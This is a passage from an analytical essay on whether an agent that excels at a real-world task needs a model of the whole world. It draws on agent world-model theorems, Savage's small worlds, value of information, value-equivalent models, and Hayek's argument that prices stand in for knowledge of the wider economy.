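There are mⁿ policies that pick one of m actions in each of n states. The observer initially considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely (a uniform prior). Each policy is then best in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. Exact ties have zero probability. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal parts, which gives the observer n log m bits of information. With two states and two actions, for example, there are four policies, so the observer learns two bits.

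The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, so even an agent with one modest goal seems to need some information about every state of the world. It needs very little, though, which makes the result weaker support for the strong version of the whole-world claim than it may appear. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities (100 × 4 × 99). The best policy carries only 200 bits of information, while recording a single bit about each probability would take 39,600 bits.

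The result also depends heavily on the uniform prior. Under this prior, every action has some chance of leading from any state to any other, so a mistake anywhere can eventually affect the reward. This is an extreme form of the connection premise, and it is an assumption rather than a finding.

A limiting case, not taken from Harwood and colleagues, shows how much this assumption matters. The environment consists of a room with ten possible temperatures and an independent card game next door with ten possible positions, which makes 100 states. A controller chooses among four heater settings and receives a reward that depends only on the temperature. The general formula gives 100 × 2 = 200 bits. But the best setting also depends only on the temperature, so the controller needs one choice out of four for each of ten temperatures, or 10 × 2 = 20 bits, none of them about the cards. Adding a perfect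 model of the game would not change its choices, because a model of the room alone is value equivalent to the full model, meaning that both give every heating plan the same value.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two parts are independent only if thousands of transition probabilities match exactly, and the uniform prior gives that a probability of zero. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to other priors that stay the same when the actions are relabelled. A prior that allows only separable worlds doesn't qualify, because swapping two heater settings in only one position of the card game would make the heating depend on the cards.

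Real rooms are not perfectly separate from their neighbours. The card players might warm the wall slightly, and the best setting could then depend on the game. But if the effect is small enough, the game can change the best setting only where two settings were almost equally good, so the wrong choice barely affects performance. The theorem doesn't cover a controller that makes such a choice, because it applies only to perfect policies. Harwood and colleagues leave imperfect policies to future work, along with policies that use memory or randomness. Leaving out imperfect policies is a large gap for the whole-world claim, since nobody expects a shipping program to be perfect.

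### Agents with patchy models

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far too large for any agent to explore thoroughly. They expect an agent to know some parts of the world accurately and others poorly, and they ask what its successes reveal about its knowledge of each part.

They first prove that, among agents that choose without randomness and consider only the current state and the goal, only perfect ones are uniformly competent. For any imperfect agent of this kind and any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent exceeds that rate. Repetition gives an idea of why. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete one task, and the tasks are independent, it is only about 37% as likely to complete 100 in a row and less than 1% as likely to complete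 500.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to any agent that meets its condition at a given depth. But they also point out that an investigator can recover an arbitrarily accurate model by making the goals deep enough. That requires the agent's failure rate to stay below some limit at every depth, which Lu and colleagues show their imperfect agents can't achieve. However, an agent that can't remember which sub-goals it has completed is at a serious disadvantage on a long list of tasks. Real planners usually keep records, so Lu and colleagues' result may not apply to them.

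Lu and colleagues also link each piece of an agent's knowledge to success at particular goals, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on only one transition probability. These goals are like the bets on a single door. An agent that does well enough on those bets must have accurate information about that door, however little it knows about the rest of the building. In one comparison at n = 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, while the earlier formula allowed 5.31%. But the investigator needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to find out which transitions qualify.

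Lu and colleagues ran one of their experiments in a maze with 625 positions. The agent planned its routes with an incomplete model that it had built from random exploration. They placed a key and a door where the model had passed their test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to take the pen and write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues write that an agent with an incomplete model can often succeed "despite having a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics".

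The experimenters chose the locations to suit the agent's knowledge, so the maze can't show how often real tasks fit what an agent knows. But one example is enough to show that an agent can excel at one task without knowing other parts of the same environment. Its performance can also mislead someone who wants to give it another job, since watching the trip to the door wouldn't have revealed the problem with the pen and paper.

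### Broad competence and narrow excellence

Richens and colleagues prove that a broadly competent agent must have a broad model, so their theorem doesn't show that excelling at one job requires such a model. If the environment is a harbour, a planner that can achieve every kind of goal there must have a good model of the harbour. To reach the strong version of the whole-world claim, one would have to expand the environment to include physics, people and institutions, and then assume that the planner could achieve goals throughout it, in which case the planner would already be a generalist.

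Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and they suggest that learning certain sets of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to handle, in principle, any task in its environment. This would support the strong version if an ordinary job contained such a set, because a specialist would then acquire a general model without anyone intending it. But the goals in the proof are bets on particular transitions, so a set that guaranteed a model of everything would have to test everything. The job of routing ships tests a planner's knowledge of tolls and storms, and perhaps of unions, but not of courtship or organic chemistry.

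Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to generalise to a wide range of real-world tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which they consider extremely hard. A company that only wants, say, good shipping routes therefore has good reason to train a specialist and avoid the expense of a generalist.

The defender has a better argument when the environment can change. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. This takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment. For example, suppose the queue outside a port and the crowding in its yard always rise and fall together. A routing program can plan well by tracking both, even if its model doesn't include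 which one causes the other. But if the port suddenly clears its yard, the program needs that information to predict whether the queue will shrink.

Real planners face changes like this, and many of the causes lie outside their domains. But the 2024 theorem applies only to agents that cope with a large enough set of changes. A program that handles every change likely to affect its routes needs to understand the causes of queues, closures and delays. It would need a causal model of the whole world only if changes anywhere could make a large difference to the best route.

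## Why a planner can leave most of the world out

Most changes in the world make little or no difference to a shipping program's best route, and tracking them takes data, computing power and time. In simple cases, decision theory can show which outside facts are worth tracking.

### Small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage defines a state of the world as a complete description of whatever is relevant. The cook's world has only two states, because the egg is either good or rotten.

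If the cook cared about every egg in a box of a dozen, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "the brown egg is rotten" would be true in 2,048 of them. A small world merges groups of a larger world's states, such as these 2,048, into single states. It ignores the differences within each group without ruling out any of the original states.

Savage sees no harm in principle in using the larger world. But a person who planned everything in advance would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail and for every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because it is so far beyond what people can do. They can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Instead, they deal with problems small enough to think through and leave other decisions until later.

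Savage also asks when a small world agrees with a larger one. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. In the small world, owning the convertible is a definite consequence with a fixed value. In the larger world, its value depends on Jones's holidays, his health and much else. The two worlds agree if

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for any two consequences f and g and any small-world event B that has some chance of happening. E is the expected value, calculated in the larger world. In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better f is than g on average.

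For example, suppose the convertible is worth $300 more than the sedan to Jones if the summer is hot and $100 more if it is cool. He considers the two equally likely, so the convertible is worth $200 more on average. If a lottery decides which car he gets, the condition holds, because the result is unrelated to the weather. Now suppose he gets the convertible if the summer is hot and the sedan if it is cool. In the small world, this arrangement is worth $100 more than a sedan (half of $200). It is really worth $150 more (half of $300), because he gets the convertible only in a hot summer. An observer who assumed the convertible was always worth $200 more would wrongly conclude that Jones thought a hot summer 75% likely.

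A planner with a single decision to make can use a small world that gives every plan the wrong value, as long as the best plan still ranks first. If a shipping program leaves out a harbour fee that is the same for every route, all its cost estimates are too low, but it still chooses the same route.

### The value of finding out

In Savage's example, the cook uses a saucer to find out whether the egg is rotten before risking the other five, and then has to wash the saucer. The value of information is the expected result of the best choice after learning a fact, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. A planner should find out a fact if that value is greater than what the planner gives up to learn it.

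Suppose a ship can take route A, which costs 100 normally and 160 during a strike, or route B, which always costs 110. If the risk of a strike is 10%, route A costs 106 on average, so the program should choose it. With a perfect strike forecast, the program would take A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, at an average cost of 101. The forecast therefore saves 5 on average.

| Risk of a strike | Average cost without the information | Average cost with it | Value of the information |
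|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 (route B) | 105 | 5 |
| 10% | 106 (route A) | 101 | 5 |
| 1% | 100.6 (route A) | 100.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100.06 (route A) | 100.01 | 0.05 |

If finding out costs 1, the program should investigate the 10% risk and ignore the 1% risk. If finding out costs 0.1, it should investigate both but still ignore the 0.1% risk. Higher stakes also make more risks worth investigating. For example, if one enquiry serves 20 identical ships, knowing about the 1% risk is worth 10.

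These results favour the graded version of the whole-world claim, since a planner should include more outside facts when modelling takes less effort or more is at stake. But as long as learning a fact takes some effort, some facts may improve the plan too little to justify that effort, and the best planner leaves them out.

A planner can be right to ignore facts and still lose a lot by ignoring them. If there are 1,000 separate risks like the smallest one in the table, the program loses 50 on average by ignoring them all. Ignoring them is still right, because investigating them all would cost 100. But a planner that could investigate them for almost nothing would have a large advantage. The selective-modelling view therefore holds only if the ignored facts are unimportant in total as well as individually.

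Real information is also less reliable than the table assumes. Suppose a newspaper warns of 80% of strikes but also gives a false warning before 5% of voyages with no strike. Route B is cheaper on average only if the chance of a strike is above one in six, or about 17%. When the usual risk is 10%, a warning raises the chance to 64%, so the program switches to B, and the newspaper saves 3.55 per voyage. When the usual risk is 1%, a warning raises the chance only to about 14%, so the program takes route A whether or not it reads the newspaper, and the newspaper saves nothing.

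However, two sources that are useless separately can be useful together. Suppose a second newspaper is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently. If both papers warn of a strike, its probability rises from 1% to about 72%. The program then switches to B, and using both papers saves about 0.3 per voyage. A planner that tested outside facts one at a time would reject both papers. This is a reason to expect broad knowledge to be worth more than testing each fact separately would suggest, although the gain here is small.

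### Models that keep only what affects the plan

Computer scientists have a version of Savage's small worlds called state abstraction, which assigns each state to a group and lets the planner treat all the states in a group as one. If any two states in the same group have, for every action, the same immediate reward and the same probability of leading to each group, then the best plan for the groups is also the best plan for the original states. The probabilities have to match because two states can give the same reward now and lead to different results later. For example, a crane with a cracked cable may work as well as a sound one until the cable breaks.

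Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more flexible standard. They start from the Bellman update, a calculation that planners use to evaluate a policy π. It takes an estimate v of how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ determines the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models can therefore ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, while classical methods of learning a model might waste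 effort on them.

Whether a simplified model gives the right average cost depends on how costs are counted. Suppose half of all ships arrive on time and half arrive four days late, and a simplified model has every ship arriving two days late. If each day of delay costs 10, the simplified model gives the correct average cost, 20, even though it is wrong about every ship. But if ships more than three days late also incur a penalty of 50, the true average is 45, while the simplified model still gives 20.

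A model that had to be value equivalent for every policy and every function would have no such freedom. Suppose a policy always chooses action a. If v is zero everywhere, the update gives r(s, a). Setting v to 1 in a single state s′ increases the update by γ p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching that state. Repeating this for every action and state gives every reward and transition probability in the environment. As with the theorems about world models, the model has to be broad only if the tasks are broad.

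MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, shows that planning with such a model can work very well. It learned to play chess, shogi, Go and dozens of Atari video games. One part of MuZero converts recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates which actions are promising and how good the position is. To choose a move, MuZero uses these hidden states to simulate many sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, and picks a move based on the results.

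During training, MuZero adjusts all three parts so that its predictions match the rewards it receives, the eventual results and the moves its searches select. Training doesn't require the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the board or screen. If clouds drift across a video game without affecting the score, the model doesn't need to represent them. Grimm and colleagues say value equivalence helps explain MuZero's success. But MuZero learned what it could leave out by playing a huge number of games, each with an exact score, and a shipping company can't send out millions of ships to learn which facts matter.

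### How people simplify a maze

People can choose a simplification much more quickly. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether people decide what to represent before they plan, and whether they choose well. Their theory gives each simplified representation c a value,

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan according to the simplified representation, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects the person has to keep in mind. In their mazes, each step cost one point and so did each obstacle that a person represented. An obstacle was therefore worth representing only if doing so saved more than about one step.

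In the first experiment, participants moved a dot through 12 mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles in new positions. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers compared ratings from 161 people with their theory's predictions for all 84 obstacles. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that were worth representing according to the theory, and the relationship was fairly strong (an effect size of 0.52; by convention, 0.5 is large).

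People might simply notice obstacles close to their route, so the researchers designed four more mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The obstacles disappeared once participants started moving. Afterwards, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. It still helped explain the results after the researchers took account of two groups who hadn't planned: 88 people who had looked at the same patterns while doing another task, and 80 who had followed a trail along somebody else's route.

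In another version, participants could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it. They were more likely to look at the obstacles that the theory rated as useful, and they looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also tested ten other explanations, including distance from the route and several standard search methods. On each of nine measures of behaviour, removing their own theory from the statistical model worsened the fit the most or second most.

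This is good evidence that people plan with selective models, but selection was easy in these mazes because there were only seven obstacles and participants could see or uncover everything that might matter. The researchers also leave open how people find good simplifications. Their program tried all 128 combinations of obstacles, made a plan with each and tested it in the complete maze, so a planner that worked this way would need a full model to find a simpler one.

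*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests how people might avoid this problem. In its computer model, a person starts simulating what will happen, looks where the simulation is heading and adds the relevant objects they find there. The model makes useful predictions even though it represents only a few of the objects. This seems a plausible way to cross a cluttered room, where the objects that matter are usually in the person's path. But a ship's captain who planned a voyage this way could miss a pay dispute, because it isn't visible along the route.

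### When less information predicts better

Extra information can make predictions worse, even when it takes no effort to gather. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), compares several prediction methods on 20 real data sets. A typical task was to say which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. A rule called take-the-best checked the most reliable clue first, such as attendance, and moved on to the next only if the schools were equal on that one. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gave a weight to every clue. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7. Regression was right slightly more often on the data used to set up the methods (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was right more often on new data (71% against 68%).

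Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain such results by distinguishing bias from variance. Bias is the error a method makes because it leaves something out or has the wrong form. Variance is the error it makes because its estimates depend on the particular examples it learned from. Each extra clue can reduce bias, but the method has to estimate the clue's weight, which adds variance.

Suppose an outside factor makes half of all voyages an hour longer and the other half an hour shorter, while unrelated causes make journey times vary with a standard deviation of about 10 hours. Leaving the factor out adds 1² = 1 to the average squared error. Including it adds about 10²/n, where n is the number of past voyages used to estimate its effect. This is about 4 with 25 voyages, so the program predicts better without the factor, but it falls to about 0.25 with 400 voyages, when including the factor gives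 better predictions.

The best model grows as the planner gets more data, but it should leave out effects too small for the data to reveal. Instead of ignoring information completely, a program can keep every clue and shrink the doubtful weights towards zero, which provides much of the same protection. The school example shows the danger of using information badly, but the extra clues may still have contained something useful.

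### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis implies that this problem is permanent and that larger computers won't solve it. Khurram Javed presented the idea at a seminar in Alberta hosted by the AI institute Amii. According to Amii's summary (2023), he claimed that the world is often several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the best policy. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote a similar statement by Javed and Sutton (2024). The slides also describe an earlier theorem, by Dong and colleagues, which limits how far a small agent that learns by trial and error can fall short of the best unlimited agent. The limit depends on the agent's size and the complexity of its environment.

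The problem may be permanent because an agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, as the informal survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the agent as a small program running inside a universal computer. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is in the same position as one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states, so even a bigger agent, which has room for a larger model, can't model everything.

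The hypothesis rules out only a complete and detailed model of the world, which nobody in this dispute thinks a planner needs. It may even support the view that a top planner needs a general ability to learn, because an agent that can't store everything does best if it keeps learning whatever its current situation requires.

### Who decides what to ignore

The strongest reply to the selective-modelling view is that someone has to understand the wider world to know which parts are safe to ignore. The shipping program could safely ignore the 1% risk of a strike only because it already had information about how often strikes happen and what they cost. A program without that information would also ignore strikes, but it would be right only by luck.

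Savage acknowledged the difficulty, saying that he couldn't formulate criteria for choosing a small world and suspected the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. He also found no way to check his condition for agreement "without taking the grand world much too seriously". *Making decisions in large worlds* concludes that standard decision theory is valid only where a person can always look before leaping. If so, a planner can't calculate the value of information about something it has never thought of. But Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that rival theories of decision-making face the same difficulty. People also face it, yet they are able to run shipping companies.

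A planner can often leave out how an outside factor works, because it only needs an estimate of how much the factor affects its results, which is easier to get. If ships keep arriving when the program predicts, whatever it leaves out can't have mattered much on those voyages. Trial and error can therefore show what to leave out when mistakes are frequent, do little harm and show up quickly. Rare disasters are harder to rule out this way. After 300 voyages without a disaster, the company can be about 95% confident that the risk is below about 1% per voyage. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 voyages without a disaster, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

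A planner's success can also hide a gap in its model, as it did with the maze agent that Lu and colleagues tested. If the model is wrong about a step the planner rarely takes, people may not notice until a plan depends on that step.

Evolution is trial and error on a much larger scale. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually over the sea. They don't need to know what the sea is, because over many generations the hatchlings that crawled the wrong way tended to die. This rule works only if nothing on land is brighter than the sea, a condition the rule itself leaves out. Where hotels light the shore, hatchlings crawl inland. Evolution can produce a good small world without a model of the larger one, but only if the larger one changes slowly and the species can survive the failures.

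A human designer can supply the judgement without waiting for failures, as the people who choose the shipping program's four feeds do. In this case the reply is correct that somebody needs broad knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the planner does. This matters for the proposal to build safe narrow systems, because the broad knowledge can stay with people.

The arrangement works less well as the surroundings change. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) points out that designers in a big world can't anticipate how an agent's design might need to change over time. One response is to let the agent revise its own categories. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses learning procedures that stay open to new concepts, because in a large world nobody can foresee everything that might be relevant. A more cautious design would have the agent stop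 and call a person whenever its predictions failed badly, though the person would have to arrive in time. The agent would then need to recognise that something was wrong, which is much easier than working out what.

### Searching for gaps and exploiting them

A stronger planner can also make its designers' simplifications less safe. Designers leave out facts that don't matter for the plans people normally consider, but a program that searches more widely may find plans for which those facts matter. Similarly, a value-equivalent model is reliable only for its stated set of policies.

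Searching also tends to pick out the plans that a model overrates. Suppose all the plans are equally good, but omissions in the model cause independent, normally distributed errors in their ratings, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the planner considers 10 plans, the one it rates highest is overrated by about 15 points on average. If it considers 1,000, the average rises to about 32 points. A planner that searches harder therefore needs a better model, or at least a separate check on the plan it has chosen. That check has to cover only the facts that matter for that plan.

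An opponent can cause worse problems by deliberately looking for what a planner omits. Savage's condition held for the lottery because the ticket numbers had nothing to do with the value of the prizes, but an opponent can create such a connection. Suppose blockades affect only 1% of voyages on route A, so the shipping program ignores them. If a gang learns this, it can block the route whenever one of the company's ships is due and demand money. Route A then costs 160 every time, and the past frequency of blockades is no longer a guide to the risk.

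The program can respond to blockades without a model of gangs. If it estimates the risk from the last 10 voyages, it will switch to route B after two blockades, because 20% is above the one-in-six threshold. If it uses the last 100 voyages, it won't switch until there have been 17 blockades, each of which costs 50 more than route B would have. The shorter record lets the program respond faster, but also makes it abandon a good route after two unlucky voyages.

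Neither record helps against an attack that ruins the company the first time, so the program needs a plan that works whatever the opponent does. Route B, which costs 110, is such a plan if the gang can't reach it. Even a program that understood the gang perfectly couldn't get the cost below 100, so a model of the gang saves at most 10 per voyage. If the gang can attack every route, there is no such limit, and the program (or somebody who supervises it) has to predict what hostile people will do next. How much a top planner needs to know about people therefore depends heavily on whether it has opponents and whether it can avoid them.

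## Prices as a substitute for knowing the whole economy

A planner can also rely on what strangers know. A firm that makes tin cans may employ nobody who knows where tin is mined, but the price it pays for tin depends on what miners, dealers and other buyers know. In a long debate over whether a government could plan a whole economy, economists worked out how much knowledge such a price can replace.

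This argument is known as the socialist calculation debate. Economist Lynne Kiesling's essay *AI and Economic Calculation*, published in Knowledge Problem, traces it to Vienna after the First World War. Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown that a government could run a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that if the state owned every factory, mine and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners couldn't tell which of the many technically possible projects were worth their cost. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes his proposal as one in which the board would treat its official prices as signals and revise them whenever shortages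 or surpluses appeared.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the debate from solving the planners' equations to collecting the facts that go into them. Hayek accepts that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy, he argues, also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle or that a warehouse has spare stock. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by using space on tramp steamers (cargo ships with no fixed route) that would otherwise sail empty or half full.

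Much of this knowledge never gets written down, and turning it into statistics can remove the details that made it useful, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. A national table might show 10,000 tonnes of spare cargo space, but that doesn't help a merchant who has 200 tonnes of cement in Lisbon and needs a ship by Thursday. The facts also go out of date quickly. Hayek concludes that the decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

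That person has the opposite problem, because he knows his own surroundings but not the rest of the economy. Hayek grants that almost anything that happens anywhere in the world might affect what that person should do, which is a very strong form of the connection premise. But Hayek says he "need not know of these events as such", only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, compared with the alternatives.

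### The tin example

Hayek imagines that somebody has found a new use for tin, or that a source of tin has failed. He thinks it very significant that the cause doesn't matter. Either way, the price rises and the users of tin economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the effects spread through the economy although perhaps only a handful of people know why.

A hypothetical market with two buyers shows why the cause doesn't matter. Suppose a can maker that already uses x tonnes of tin a year would gain (100 − x) thousand dollars from one more tonne, and a solder maker that already uses x tonnes would gain (160 − x) thousand. Each keeps buying until another tonne would be worth less than it costs.

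| | Tin for sale (tonnes) | Price per tonne ($ thousand) | Can maker buys | Solder maker buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| A mine closes | 80 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Solder maker needs 20 tonnes more at any given price | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

In both of the later cases, the can maker sees a price of 90 and cuts its use from 20 tonnes to 10. It would buy the same amount if it had a complete model of the tin market.

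A single planner with all the facts couldn't improve on this division of the tin. If f₁ and f₂ are the total values that the two firms get from their tin, the sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) is greatest when

f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = p

where f′ is the value of one more tonne and p is the same number for both firms. If another tonne were worth 90 to one firm and 70 to the other, moving a tonne between them would create a gain of about 20. Hayek points out that even a planner who knew everything would need numbers like p, because nobody could work through the whole economy again for every small adjustment.

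A price is one kind of interface signal, a message from outside a domain that gives a planner enough to choose well inside it without a model of what produced the message. The shipping program's forecast of wave heights is another. In the previous section's terms, the price is value equivalent to a model of the tin market, as long as the can maker is only deciding how much to buy now.

The current price is not enough for a decision that depends on future prices. Suppose the can maker could install a machine that replaces 6 tonnes of tin a year with a substitute costing $80,000 a tonne. The machine costs $50,000 and saves $5,000 for every month that tin stays at $90,000 a tonne, so it pays for itself only if the high price lasts more than ten months. If the price is high because a mine flooded, the mine might reopen in three months, but if the cause is a new use for tin, the high price might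 be permanent. Today's price is the same in both cases, so the can maker has a reason to ask about the cause. It could learn most of what it needs from a price for tin delivered next year, but markets offer such prices for only some goods and dates.

### Not needing the whole, and not being able to have it

Hayek's essay offers two separate replies to the claim that excelling at a real-world task requires a model of the whole world. First, a local planner doesn't need to know the whole economy, because prices give it enough information. Second, no planner could know the whole economy, because the relevant facts are too scattered and short-lived to collect.

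Hayek's point that nobody could know everything about an economy is less damaging to the whole-world claim than it sounds. Much of the general model that the strong version requires is the kind of knowledge he is willing to leave to experts. He thinks nobody can collect all the details, such as which steamer has room on Thursday. A defender of the strong version can accept this and still insist that a planner needs the general model. Hayek's argument does show that a general model isn't enough, because even a system that understood the economics of shipping perfectly would not find the half-empty steamer unless somebody told it where to look.

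The claim that local planners don't need to know the whole economy conflicts with the strong version of the thesis that excelling at a real-world task requires a model of the whole world. Whether the claim is true depends on how fully the prices a planner sees reflect what matters to that planner.

### What a price leaves out

Prices don't automatically include environmental costs, as Fernández Salguero notes. If a cheap fuel makes people near a port ill and nobody charges the shipowner for the harm, a program that minimises cost will choose that fuel. This is a serious objection to deploying the program, but it doesn't show that the program is bad at the task its designers set, which was to keep costs low. The omission hurts the program's performance only when somebody responds to the harm, for instance when the port bans the fuel.

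Rare breakdowns are harder to dismiss because prices may not show whether suppliers are likely to fail together. Suppose a factory buys a part from two suppliers, each of which fails to deliver in one year out of 100. If the failures are independent, both suppliers fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. But if breakdowns at a shared refinery cause the failures, they fail together once in 100 years. The part might cost the same in either case. Fernández Salguero cites research showing that disturbances in single industries need not cancel out when many others depend on a few central suppliers. A buyer that wants to know its risk therefore needs more information than prices provide, although a list of its suppliers' suppliers might be enough.

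Somebody also has to know the underlying facts before a price can reflect them. If nobody in the tin trade knew that a mine had closed, the price wouldn't rise until deliveries failed to arrive. One firm can safely stop following the mines because others still follow them, but if every firm and dealer stopped, the price would be a much poorer guide. Traders who want to beat the market must know something that the price doesn't yet reflect.

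Large buyers have another reason to look beyond the price, because their own purchases change it. In the first row of the table, the solder maker treats the price as fixed, buys 80 tonnes at $80,000 each and gains $3.2 million. But if the 100 tonnes will be sold at whatever price clears the market, each tonne the solder maker leaves for the can maker lowers the price by $1,000. A solder maker that knows this buys only about 53 tonnes, at about $53,000 each, and gains almost $4.3 million, a third more, by predicting how the can maker will respond.

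This supports the graded version, as did the shipping program whose choices could change the canal toll. But the solder maker needed only one extra number, how much the price falls for each tonne it doesn't buy. It might learn that number from past sales without knowing that its rival makes cans. The number stops being reliable if the rival notices the strategy and starts bluffing, or if a regulator objects.

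### A sudden export ban

An export ban is a much harder case for Hayek than a flooded mine. Suppose a firm makes electric motors from a metal that comes almost entirely from one country and costs $50 a kilogram. (All the numbers are invented.) If that country banned exports, the price elsewhere would rise to $200, and the firm couldn't get enough metal to stay open. Shutting down would cost it $30 million, which it could avoid by buying a $200,000 reserve of the metal in advance.

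Suppose dealers hear rumours of a ban and put its probability at 2%. They can store the metal, so they bid its price up to about $53, the average of $50 and $200 weighted by those odds. The firm should build the reserve, because a 2% chance of losing $30 million costs it $600,000 on average. But the price would also be $53 if demand for motors elsewhere had grown slightly, in which case the firm should use slightly less metal. The firm therefore can't tell from the price alone whether to buy more metal or less. Hayek's tin users don't face this problem, because they should respond the same way to both of the causes he describes.

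The firm still doesn't need a theory of the exporting country's politics. A rough estimate from somebody who follows its trade ministry would do, since the reserve is worth buying if the risk is above about 0.7%. An insurer's quote for covering a shutdown would also give the firm some idea of the risk. Both are interface signals, but the firm has to know to ask for them.

Once the ban begins, a price of $200 gives every user a good reason to economise. But users can't tell from the price whether the government will grant licences, whether a refinery in a third country depends on the banned ore, or whether the obvious substitute will be banned next. Prices may also stop moving because governments cap them or sellers ration their regular customers. Hayek acknowledges that prices work less well as they become rigid, though he adds that other terms of the contract still adjust. For example, a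 supplier might keep its old price but quote delivery in nine months.

The firm has to answer these questions quickly, and it may have no similar ban to learn from. A planner with broad knowledge has an advantage here over one that reads a fixed set of prices, so the export ban is good evidence for the weak version and some evidence for the graded one. It is weaker evidence for the strong version, because the firm can divide the work between people, such as a trade lawyer who knows nothing about motors and an engineer who knows nothing about trade law. A firm that already had a supplier in another country would also have much less to find out.

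### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes him describing the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", whose equations a computer could solve in under half a second. Hayek had objected that nobody could supply the numbers to put into those equations. Recent AI has revived the debate because it might help supply those numbers. According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu has suggested that AI may undermine the strongest argument against central planning.

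*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most detailed case that AI favours central control. It argues that AI can record tacit knowledge (skills and judgements that people can't easily put into words) by learning it from transcripts, sensor data and records of experts at work. AI also lets one decision-maker take in far more information at once. Hayek's shopkeeper knew more about local customers than any distant executive, but detailed sales data from every store can now give Walmart's headquarters the advantage.

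Their model is of a firm, with a headquarters and N local managers. Coordination multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ, but only for the K branches whose information headquarters can process. A manager working alone can realise a share α of the value that the same effort would have with headquarters' help. If local knowledge can't be transferred, the firm does better when managers own their branches, as Hayek would expect. If it can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be better when

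λ > (N/K) (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For example, with 20 cafés, α = 0.5 and a headquarters that can process five cafés, central ownership is better if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than about 6.2. If AI lets the headquarters process all 20, the threshold falls to about 1.6. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds. The model gives a clear reason why AI could matter, but it assumes that knowledge has become transferable, which is the main point in dispute.

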